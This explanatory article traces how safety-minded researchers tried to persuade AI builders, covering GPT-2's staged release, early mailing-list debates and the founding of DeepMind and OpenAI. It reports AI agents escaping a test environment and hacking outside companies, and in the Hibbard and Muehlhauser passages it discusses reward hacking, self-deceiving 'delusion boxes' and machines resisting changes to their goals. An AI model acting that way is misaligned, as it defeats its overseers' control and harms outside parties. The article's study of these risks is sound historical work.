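# How safety-minded researchers have tried to persuade AI builders

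## Who has tried to persuade whom, and how can success be measured?

Since about 2000, people who believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do grave harm have tried to change what its builders do. The harms they fear range from deliberate misuse, such as automated propaganda and hacking, to humans losing control of AI systems. They appealed directly to the builders because, for most of that time, few laws governed the training of AI models.

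Safety-minded researchers, inside or outside companies, aim mainly to prevent serious harm from AI. Capability-focused builders are people and organisations that aim mainly to make AI systems more capable. Many people have belonged to both groups, and persuasion has often taken place between colleagues. Jack Clark ran the policy team at OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, and in 2019 helped to announce one of its models while warning of the harm it might do. Clark left in December 2020 and a few months later emerged as a co-founder of Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's founders made safety its declared purpose, and it is also a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable models of their time.

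### Why builders resist

Some builders doubt that there is a danger. For *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a 2022 Oxford thesis that draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, Shevlane asked the most senior researcher at a large industry laboratory what they would do with a model that seemed harmful on balance. The researcher could not think of such a case, because they saw knowledge as ultimately a net good. Other builders accept the danger but think it is decades away, so any sacrifice today seems premature to them. Others expect safety work to slow them down, and ask how much computing, ability, time or revenue they would lose (the "safety cost", or "alignment tax"). A doctoral student in Canada told Shevlane that all of their research was going to be "pretty harmful", but that they carried on because someone else would do it otherwise.

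That last reason is the hardest to argue with, because a developer can fully agree about the risk and still hold it. In the summer of 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. They acknowledged that no laboratory could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. If two equally strong developers both slow down, both are safer and neither loses ground. If only one does, it falls behind, and the world is hardly safer, since the other continues. Each therefore does better by continuing, whatever it expects the other to do, and they end up in a race that both would have preferred to avoid.

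The trap depends on what developers believe. A developer that thought the next step would probably ruin everyone, itself included, would see nothing to gain by getting there first, and would stop if it could trust the others to stop too. So researchers can try to change a developer's estimate of the danger or its expectations about rivals.

### The means and the main dates

Safety-minded researchers have used seven means of persuasion:

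- argument, in books, papers, talks and private conversation;
- technical results that make a model safer and that builders also find useful;
- founding a company, so as to build the technology more carefully than others would;
- open letters, which show how many people share a worry;
- resignation, often with a public explanation;
- written standards that commit a developer to tests and to limits;
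- example, in the hope of a "race to the top" in which rivals match good conduct.

A short chronology:

- About 2000: the discussion of AI's dangers gathers on internet mailing lists.
- 2014: the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that machines far cleverer than people could threaten human existence.
- 2015: OpenAI begins as a non-profit laboratory.
- 2019: OpenAI holds back its language model GPT-2 and releases it in stages.
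- 2021: former OpenAI employees found Anthropic.
- March 2023: an open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its first safety framework, a set of rules on dangerous abilities and how to respond to them.
- May 2024: senior safety researchers leave OpenAI, one of them with public criticism.
- April 2026: Anthropic withholds a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release.
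- July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies, an incident that led it to pause training.

### Six questions for any claim of success

A developer may adopt a safety measure after an appeal without adopting it because of the appeal. Six questions help to tell the difference.

1. Did practice change, or only words? Practice means training, testing, release and staffing. A promise counts once somebody acts on it.
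2. Did the change follow the appeal? A measure already under way owes nothing to it.
3. Did the builder name the appeal as a reason? Such testimony helps, though companies like to credit their consciences and seldom mention fear of bad press.
4. Did it cost anything? A builder may take a free step without having changed its mind.
5. Did it last once rivals or revenue pressed against it?
6. What else could explain it? Commercial interest, publicity, law and technical limits are the usual candidates.

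The answers often rely on what companies and their chief executives have said about themselves, and both have an interest in how they are portrayed.

### A worked case: the staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. It could write passages of fairly coherent prose. The largest version had 1.5 billion weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and cannot run without. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said that it would publish a small version, a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the training data, the training code and the larger versions' weights because it feared that people would use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse and spam.

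In May OpenAI named the policy "staged release". It would publish ever larger versions and use the time between them to watch what people did with the smaller ones. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's final report, lists the releases as 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, four outside research groups working by agreement with OpenAI studied misuse, bias and detection.

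OpenAI's second aim, which matters more here, was to change how the whole field published. The year before, some of its staff had joined academics in writing a report on the malicious use of AI, which raised the possibility of delaying some publications. One of the report's authors later told Shevlane that on publication norms "talk is cheap". GPT-2 gave OpenAI a chance to act on them. A senior OpenAI employee described the decision as partly symbolic, saying that norms had to start shifting while the idea still seemed like a joke, or they would not be ready when they mattered. The same person recalled reading a Google blog post in January 2019 about generating long articles, and wanting OpenAI to frame the subject before anyone else did. In its announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and expected that others could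 reproduce the model. It hoped to gain time for a discussion.

Much of the early discussion was hostile. According to the forum post *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, the dominant reaction in the news and on Twitter was that OpenAI wanted publicity, though the post adds that those channels select for anger. Researchers complained that journalists had tried the model before scientists could. One joked that GPT-2 was "dangerous now" because it had beaten the previous record on a standard measure by 0.8. Rowan Zellers, who led the team behind a similar model called Grover, thought that withholding the model was the greater danger, because defenders could not study what attackers would eventually build. Both sides also made more patient arguments. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, made a case for release without claiming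 to know the answer, while The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company.

What other developers did is better evidence than what they said. The table draws mainly on Shevlane.

| Who | When | What they did with their own model | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | May 2019 | Kept the larger version back until OpenAI released its own | Alignment with OpenAI's policy |
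| University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI (Grover) | May 2019 | Kept the largest version from the public until September, but gave it to researchers who asked | To avoid upsetting worried colleagues |
| Connor Leahy, a student in Germany | June 2019 | Dropped a plan to publish a copy of GPT-2 | To support a norm of caution |
| AI21 Labs | August 2019 | Released only a size that OpenAI had already matched | Respect for colleagues, despite doubts about the risk |
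| NVIDIA | August 2019 | Published the training code of a much larger model but kept the weights | Fear of bad press, according to an OpenAI employee |
| Two graduate students at Brown University | August 2019 | Published a full-size copy | To show how easy copying was, and to give researchers a model to study |
| Salesforce | September 2019 | Published a slightly larger model | Reproducible science and better defences |
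| Microsoft | Early 2020 | Kept the weights of a model eleven times the size of GPT-2 | Worry about generated text, according to an OpenAI employee |

Practice did change after the appeal. Shevlane calls the result a partial success and estimates that it took four to seven months before a malicious actor could have downloaded a comparable model. On 20 August, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that nobody had yet publicly released a model of the full size. The Brown students announced theirs two days later.

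Of those who held back, Hugging Face, AI21 and Leahy named OpenAI's policy or the norm behind it as a reason. Leahy's case is the most instructive because we can see which argument worked. Leahy had announced the copy in defiance of OpenAI. Clark and two of the model's creators explained on a call how propagandists might use such a system, and Leahy came away better informed but still inclined to publish. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation in Berkeley, then conceded that releasing this model would do little harm, but argued that the important question was whether AI developers would later feel free to take their time over far more powerful systems. Leahy changed course at once, not wanting to become famous as the first person to break the norm. Leahy was a student with no product to sell who already admired the institute, and the copy turned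 out to be weaker than GPT-2. Still, an argument about what other people would do persuaded Leahy after an argument about danger had failed.

Companies gave up little by showing restraint, and they showed it most where it didn't interfere with their other work. OpenAI faced ridicule and gave its policy staff a great deal of work, but it had no commercial product at the time and kept training bigger models. GPT-3, which appeared in 2020, had over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. NVIDIA sells the chips on which such models run, so publishing code that helped customers train them was good for its business whether or not it released the weights. Google was even less consistent. Its researchers withheld the weights of a chatbot in January 2020, citing safety and bias among their concerns, but its cloud computing arm had already given free computing to people copying GPT-2. Leahy received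 about $43,000 worth, by Leahy's own estimate. The Brown students received some $500,000 worth, but said that they wasted most of it and that a patient person could do the job for under $10,000. One of the students explained the generosity as marketing for Google's own chips.

Other explanations fit much of the record. Hugging Face had borrowed heavily from OpenAI's work, and one of its staff told Shevlane that publishing first would have been unfair. The claims about NVIDIA's and Microsoft's motives come from an OpenAI employee, who had reason to overestimate the company's influence, and Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers themselves. If fear of bad press was the motive, OpenAI had still changed its rivals' behaviour, but by making release embarrassing rather than by convincing anyone it was dangerous.

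OpenAI's eventual decision to publish the full model also has more than one explanation. In its *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the company reported no strong evidence of misuse. It also cited a Cornell University survey in which people rated the credibility of the full model's writing at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public. But a partner institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. The senior employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision, and Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy could no longer stop a motivated imitator.

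Staged release did not last as an industry practice. CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation about Publication Norms in the AI Research Community* records that no firm publishing norm came out of 2019. OpenAI used the method again in 2021 for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. It had already chosen tighter control for GPT-3. Customers sent text to a model on OpenAI's computers and got text back, and the weights never left the company. This let OpenAI watch for misuse and cut off offenders. GPT-3 was also the company's first commercial product, so restricting access served both safety and revenue. Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, tried a gradual approach in 2022 and offered access to a hosted model before publishing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days later. Most developers settled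 on testing a model, adding safeguards and then releasing it.

Willison noted in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) that anyone could by then train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20. Clark had grown more cautious, and in a retrospective that year, excerpted in *GPT2 five years on*, warned against policies that depend entirely on one confident forecast of risk. Clark still supported a less famous proposal from the original announcement, that governments should monitor what AI systems can do.

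In April 2026, Anthropic also withheld a model from the public, limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive security work. It released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Clark's career links the two decisions, but the evidence behind them differed greatly. OpenAI had acted in 2019 on a guess about what people might do with fluent text. Anthropic could point to thousands of serious flaws that its model had found in real software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Those findings could explain Anthropic's caution even if the example of GPT-2 had no influence on it.

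## Why did the early arguments on mailing lists change so few AI projects?

In the early 2000s, much of the debate about AI's dangers took place on a few internet mailing lists. The Extropians' list attracted people who hoped technology would free humanity from ageing and other biological limits. SL4 was for discussing more radical futures, and the AGI list was for people interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match humans at almost any mental task. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote to all three, had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argued that superhuman machines would probably destroy humanity unless their designers gave them the right goals from the start. The institute called a machine with such goals "Friendly AI".

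By 2012, several people working towards AGI agreed with the institute that AGI might wipe out humanity, but they continued their work.

### Yudkowsky and Hibbard

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, worked mainly on software for displaying weather data. In a 2001 column for a computer graphics journal, he proposed giving intelligent machines feelings towards people instead of laws to obey. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability permanently into more capable machines, which would receive a reward when people were happy and a penalty when they were not. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns the behaviour that earns it the most reward.

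Yudkowsky used Hibbard's proposal as an example of technical failure in a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes. He told a story about a US Army neural network that was meant to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He then asked whether a superintelligent machine built to Hibbard's plan would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. On 5 June 2006, Hibbard (2006) complained that the column had never mentioned neural networks like the army's.

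Yudkowsky (2006) replied the next day, in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, that the problem was general. He argued that a machine that learns from examples is corrected only on things it has already encountered. While it is too weak to make molecular smiley faces, nobody can mark them as wrong. By the time it can make them, a galaxy full of them would far outweigh its makers' frowns.

In a second email on 12 June, Yudkowsky distinguished between telling two things apart and classifying them as people would wish. Any program can tell a smiley from a human face, because the images differ. But the images don't determine which of them should count as a happy person. Suppose trainers show a machine three smiles marked as good, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and cars marked as bad. Many rules fit those examples, and only some of them count a smiley as a smile. More computing power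 won't help the machine work out which rule its trainers had in mind.

Hibbard answered on 15 June that the scenario contradicted itself, because it assumed a machine clever enough to rule the world but too stupid to tell a smiley from a person. Hibbard argued that people largely agree about what counts as human, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to agree with them if it was rewarded for doing so. In a 2004 paper, Hibbard had already abandoned permanent wiring in favour of a machine that kept relearning what happiness looks like, guided by people's approval. Yudkowsky thought this changed nothing, since tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might satisfy such a machine. Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), a public summary, accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason.

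Yudkowsky had the stronger argument on the central point. If a machine's reward is agreement with people, its makers still have to make sure that it counts the right things as agreement. But Hibbard was right that one vivid failure doesn't prove that every design of this type must fail. Neither could run a test. Hibbard said there was "no chance" that anyone would try to build a superintelligence from the 2001 column, and promised to intervene if anyone did.

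Hibbard repeated the basic idea in a 2008 paper and withdrew it only in September 2012. *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012) acknowledges that the machine would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. Hibbard credited this point to a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematics of ideal intelligent agents, and to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. Hibbard still thought the smiley-face argument was mistaken, but called it moot.

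By then Hibbard was working on a related flaw, which *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) takes from Dewey and from Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau. Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets a machine change what it observes, including its own reward. Let p be the machine's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and r the average reward, below 1, that it can get without the box. The box gives the maximum reward of 1, so using it is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most rp + (1 − p). Using the box is certain to look better once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds if r is one half. As the machine explores, p can rise towards 1, and the machine will then choose to deceive itself.

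Hibbard's remedy was to have the machine first build a model of the world from its observations, and then judge outcomes by the state of that model. Hibbard compared this to a dog owner who wants the dogs resting out of sight in the kitchen to be well, and who gains nothing from a false picture of them. The paper supports the remedy with two worked examples but no general proof. It also relies on a description, given in advance, that picks out real people in the machine's model, so some of Yudkowsky's old worry remains. Other researchers took up the work, and *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) discusses Hibbard's result alongside its own.

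This was a partial success for the institute's cause and a smaller one for Yudkowsky's emails. Hibbard came to accept that a machine can satisfy the measure of a goal while defeating its purpose, but he did so years later and credited people who had stated the problem mathematically. Relations did improve, and the institute gave Hibbard a prize in 2012 for a paper on AGI safety. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) lists MIRI among Hibbard's affiliations and places Yudkowsky at the forefront of warnings about machines with badly chosen goals. It also proposes to fix the 2001 error by judging each outcome according to the values of people at a different time, so that the machine gains nothing by changing those values. All of this work was theoretical, and it did not change any working system.

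### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel ran a company called Novamente and led OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. The institute helped pay for OpenCog's start in 2008 and made Goertzel its Director of Research. After a change of leadership, the institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, and so lost whatever influence a funder has over a project's design. Goertzel stayed on as an adviser.

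In October 2010, after followers of the institute attacked OpenCog in comments on Goertzel's blog, Goertzel (2010) replied in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The Scary Idea is that building advanced AGI without a design that is provably safe, or close to it, will very probably end the human race. Goertzel had not found a clear argument for this, so he put together one with four premises from conversations and online writings.

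| Premise, as Goertzel put it | Goertzel's view |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds is very unlikely to be friendly to people. | Reasonably plausible, though great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. |
| Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values may soon drift away from them. | Doubtful. Human values have changed throughout history and take many forms, so they are probably robust. |
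| Once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely: it improves itself so fast that people have little hope of stopping it. | Possible, but very unlikely until a machine has obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and progress to that point will be fairly gradual. |
| A hard takeoff will very probably end badly unless the machine has a provably Friendly design. | Unknown. The odds depend on features that researchers will discover by experimenting with early AGIs. |

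Goertzel accepted that the conclusion made sense given the premises, but he largely rejected the last three. The conclusion depends heavily on how strong those premises are. If a hard takeoff has an even chance of happening, and four in five hard takeoffs end badly, the risk of disaster by this route is 40%. That would justify enormous caution, but it is well short of the near-certainty that some of the institute's followers claimed.

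The second premise may not be what the institute meant. A reader of Goertzel's post on the forum LessWrong, which Yudkowsky had founded, said the main worry was getting roughly human values into a machine in the first place, not drift. The reader added that most programmers underestimate how hard this is. Goertzel's reply about the robustness of human values doesn't address that difficulty.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI. A proof about a physical machine depends on current physics, which scientists may revise. Nobody knows how to turn "safety" or "friendliness" into a precise mathematical goal. And a highly intelligent machine with realistic computing resources would probably have to be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing to be practical. He worried more that malicious people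 would use early AGIs to cause massive destruction.

### Muehlhauser's dialogues of 2012

Luke Muehlhauser joined the institute in 2011 and soon became its executive director. *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, one of his published exchanges with researchers, sets out his plan for persuading builders. He argued that a select few people were doing the most promising work on AGI. If the institute convinced even some of them that progress only shortened the time left to solve the safety problem, key discoveries might come years or decades later. There were precedents for such a change of mind. Joseph Rotblat had resigned from the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience, and Yudkowsky had wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible before turning against the idea. But Rotblat's example is discouraging, because the project built the bomb anyway.

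The plan was a response to Hibbard, who had just argued that trying to slow AI down was futile because businesses, armies, investors and medical researchers all had strong reasons to want more capable AI. Hibbard also feared a machine that perfectly served a few rich and powerful owners more than one that misunderstood human values.

*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) began badly for an attempt at persuasion. Goertzel had once tweeted a line by the novelist William Burroughs dismissing rational thought as a failed experiment, and Muehlhauser asked whether he had reason to reject the laws of logic and probability. Goertzel had thought the line was funny. They spent several long messages on the foundations of probability, consciousness and psychic phenomena before discussing AGI.

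Muehlhauser and Goertzel disagreed about whether a very intelligent machine could keep a very stupid goal, such as reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought it could, because intelligence helps a machine reach its goals but doesn't choose them, and a machine with that goal has a reason to stop anyone from changing it. Goertzel thought real systems, with their limited computing power, would act partly on processes other than explicit goals, and that their goals would change as they interacted with the world. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), they applied these views to two claims by Nick Bostrom. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Goertzel allowed that this might be true in principle, but said only likely combinations mattered in practice. The second is that machines with many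 different final goals would seek some of the same things along the way, such as resources. Bostrom claimed this for a "wide range" of goals, and Goertzel objected that the machines people built might fall outside that range.

Goertzel complained again that nobody had written the case down. After the 2010 post, a member of the institute's staff had promised a rigorous argument for the Scary Idea but never delivered it. Others told him he would find the argument if he studied Yudkowsky's blog posts long enough. Muehlhauser had "the same complaint" and wished that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written a proper philosophical paper ten years earlier. He offered a recent paper on the basics that he had written with his colleague Anna Salamon. Goertzel agreed with most of it, because its claim was only that an uncontrolled AGI could destroy everything people value.

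Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University in Philadelphia, was blunter. That paper had recommended speeding up safety research and slowing down work on capabilities. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), Wang gave four reasons for calling this advice wrong:

1. It rested on speculation about a kind of AGI that nobody would ever build.
2. Only research could show which kinds were possible, and banning research because of imaginary risks would do as much harm as risky research.
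3. An intelligent machine would adapt to its experience, so its behaviour would depend mainly on its education. No designer could guarantee a safe AI, just as no parent could guarantee a child who would never commit a crime.
4. Yudkowsky's approach had serious conceptual problems, and most AGI researchers had ignored it without bothering to criticise it.

Muehlhauser answered that the paper's definition of AGI was broad enough to include Wang's, and that a machine's final goals could stay fixed while its plans adapted. Wang had also said that only more research on all related topics could make AGI safer, and Muehlhauser asked whether people should make bird flu deadlier on the same grounds. He partly agreed with Wang about Yudkowsky's approach, saying that Friendly AI "looks impossible right now" but might be the only way to secure a good future. Wang was not persuaded. He thought that a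 builder who didn't yet know how AGI worked couldn't know how to make it safe, and that nobody had the evidence to ask others to slow down.

Wang argued that nobody can design a safe AGI and that raising one is as uncertain as raising a child. A reader pointed out that this is an argument against funding safety research, but hardly a reason to build an AGI.

### Signs of influence, and a turn away from outreach

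A few people with more influence did listen. Shane Legg, who took part in these debates, co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. In May 2011 Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped create Skype, discussed the institute with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic. In the edited record of the conversation (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn said the institute's biggest contribution was pointing out the problem at all, since the AI developers he had spoken to weren't necessarily aware of it. He also quoted Moshe Looks, described as Google's lead AGI developer, who had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right!" The remark is good evidence that the argument had reached a large company, but Tallinn did not mention anything that Looks or Google had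 done differently as a result.

In October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Karnofsky, Amodei and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky had "never held out much hope" of approaching a careless AGI project decades later and handing it results that would make its system safe. He thought the builders would need to have worked with far greater concern from the beginning. MIRI was mainly trying to gather people who would do the research themselves, rather than to influence anyone else. Muehlhauser had moved the institute from strategy to technical research at the start of 2013, partly because academics were more interested in technical work.

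Steinhardt saw a trade-off between technical work and outreach. The more technical work safety researchers do in advance, the later a developer can add the results to a system. If safety has to be built in from the start, less technical work may be enough, but somebody has to persuade developers early, which takes much more outreach. MIRI believed that safety had to be built in from the start, but expected little from trying to persuade developers to do it. Its strategy made sense only if a sufficiently careful project, perhaps its own, could finish before the others.

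### Explaining the poor result

The early arguments had very little to change. Goertzel estimated in 2012 that programmers had implemented about half of OpenCog's design. Karnofsky told Tallinn that building safety tools so early was like designing Facebook before the internet existed. Neither side had a dangerous system to examine, so both based their arguments on imagined ones. The institute's supporters may also have focused on the wrong builders. Tallinn expected the important advances to come from neuroscientists and AGI start-ups, with Google as a possible exception among large companies. Amodei suggested that Google, Facebook or a similar company might soon change everyone's idea of what intelligent systems were like, which was much closer to what happened.

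The institute also had no method to offer a builder who agreed with it. *Creating Friendly AI* was its main early design document, but in 2006 Yudkowsky could not think of one positive proposal in it that still seemed correct, apart from a standard piece of mathematics. "It is far easier to say what is wrong than what is right," Yudkowsky told Hibbard. The only thing a convinced builder could do immediately was abandon the project. This lack of a method probably explains more of the arguments' failure than the institute's manner does, because it applies even to people who accepted the danger.

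The vocabulary put people off. Readers of the Wang dialogue called Muehlhauser's jargon alienating and possibly condescending, and Amodei found the terms "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that they might not apply to anything that happened. But Goertzel, Wang and Hibbard knew the terms well and still disagreed.

The effect of being outsiders is harder to judge. Yudkowsky never attended college, as Scientific American notes in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Karnofsky thought the institute's staff lacked the technical credentials and accomplishments one would expect from anyone hoping to contribute to AI, and suggested that the institute prove itself by producing something useful, such as better speech recognition. Tallinn thought this was like requiring a cure for a fatal disease to have some other use. GiveWell (2010) had already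 regretted that many people "laugh off" the subject, while advising that the institute was not a strong choice for donors. Better credentials might have won a wider hearing, but they weren't enough on their own. Hibbard, who had a university post and published in journals, still admitted that he had little success reaching the wider public.

Some of the builders' objections were sound. Muehlhauser conceded that the institute had never properly written up its case, which people should at least do before asking others to abandon their life's work. Later events have also matched some of the builders' expectations better than the institute's. Language models improved over many versions, and researchers could study each in turn, much as Goertzel had expected of early AGIs. Developers now shape a model's behaviour mainly by training it, which is closer to Wang's idea of educating an AI than to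 a mathematical proof. Neither fact rules out a hard takeoff later.

The builders had no proof of safety either. Hibbard took eleven years to find a fatal flaw in a design meant to protect people, which supports the institute's view that such flaws are easy to miss. Goertzel admitted that intuition was the basis for believing a well-raised OpenCog would be benevolent, just as it was for the institute's fears. But as Goertzel told Muehlhauser, a rough hunch is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's takes an ironclad argument or a great deal of public hysteria.

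## Did warnings about AI lead people to found AI companies?

Early warnings about AI may have led some people to start building it, though they persuaded very few to stop. On 3 February 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when almost nobody took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

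The post was partly a taunt, since Yudkowsky had publicly blamed Altman and other builders for humanity's probable end and considers OpenAI's launch a disaster. For the charge to be true, the warnings must have led people to found companies, and those companies must have brought powerful AI closer than it would otherwise have been. Letters and emails from the time can help check the first claim, but the second is much harder to verify.

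### DeepMind

Shane Legg knew the safety community long before he co-founded DeepMind. He had worked for one of Goertzel's earlier companies around 2000, and the Singularity Institute gave him a $10,000 prize for his 2008 doctoral work, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Shane Legg*. In a 2011 interview for LessWrong, after DeepMind had been founded, he ranked AI as the greatest threat to humanity this century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease.

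The institute also helped that company find its first investor. Peter Thiel, who had made a fortune from PayPal and Facebook, was one of the institute's main donors and backed its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Legg and Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, went to the 2010 summit hoping to meet him. Hassabis had prepared for a year. Business Insider, citing The New York Times, reports that he opened with chess, which Thiel loved, and the different strengths of the bishop and the knight. Thiel agreed to see the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, DeepMind's first significant funding. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, credits Yudkowsky with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders and helping connect the company with Thiel. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also says Yudkowsky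 played a part in the introduction.

This part of Altman's remark therefore holds up. But Hassabis recalled in 2026 that the business plan had been to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, as McDowell (2026) reports, which was not an appeal to fear. The safety community gave DeepMind a co-founder who shared the community's worries and a chance to meet a rich man who didn't find AGI absurd, but Hassabis had his own reasons for wanting to build AGI.

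Jaan Tallinn invested later. He skipped the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of DeepMind, according to his comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. In the 2011 exchange that Karnofsky and Tallinn recorded, he put the probability of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits. But he also said that the world needed "many more safety-conscious research groups", commercial or not, and that he knew of between two and five. On that view, a company with Legg in charge of safety was an improvement.

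Tallinn saw the drawback too, and asked Karnofsky whether groups with competing AGIs would face "enormous strategic pressure" to make theirs the most powerful. Karnofsky agreed, but thought it hardly mattered, because the first reckless owner to switch one on would probably win. Amodei, who was on the original call, raised a different worry, that if nobody knew what the bomb looked like, trying to defuse it might set it off.

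When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the founders made the sale conditional on an ethics board that would oversee how Google used their technology. Google never published the members' names. Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024) describes a 2015 meeting at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, after which Google let the board lapse. DeepMind's founders then spent years asking for a legal structure that would give them more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had refused, and that a council of mostly Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work. The founders' fears had changed the terms of the sale, but they could not enforce those terms once Google owned and funded the company.

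### OpenAI

Google's purchase and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published the same year, both alarmed Musk. He recommended the book in August 2014 and added that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, praised it in a February 2015 blog post, in which he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Musk and Altman accepted the danger and responded by starting another project, although Bostrom had warned that competing projects would be tempted to neglect safety to finish first.

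Messages that later came out in litigation record their reasoning, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of them. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" and expected to recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers. A month later he wrote that "safety should be a first-class requirement" and suggested that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, decide how to use the technology for the good of the world. He also advised holding back a planned letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way, and Musk replied that he agreed with all of it.

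These emails are good evidence because neither man was writing for the public. But Altman was asking for help from a rich man known to fear AI, so he had good reason to stress safety. That doubt applies less to Musk's messages. In November 2015, Musk told Altman that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, "action should follow belief", even if that left him less time for SpaceX and Tesla.

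Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its non-profit mission, and the case went to trial in California in spring 2026. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes an October 2015 email in which Altman proposed a Safety Board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. By November he planned to put a similar rule into the bylaws and refer to it in researchers' contracts. The exhibits also show that in January 2016, within weeks of OpenAI's launch, Hassabis, who led its main rival, objected to Musk's and Altman's praise of open-source AI, calling the approach "actually very dangerous" and no cure for the safety problem. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, privately accepted some of this. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI, but that sharing everything was the right way to attract recruits in the meantime.

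Musk gave a simpler explanation in court, according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. He testified that OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people than AI. Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived. Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it’s not OK to ‘loot a charity’* reports that Musk also mentioned a meeting with Barack Obama that had failed to address the risks, and that the lawyers disputed how much safety had mattered to him. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called them a "jackass" when they challenged him about AI safety.

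The emails deserve more weight than Musk's testimony, because he was testifying in his own lawsuit about events a decade earlier. They support what he said about Google, but they don't show that one conversation was decisive. The verdict doesn't help settle the question, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Fortune, 2026).

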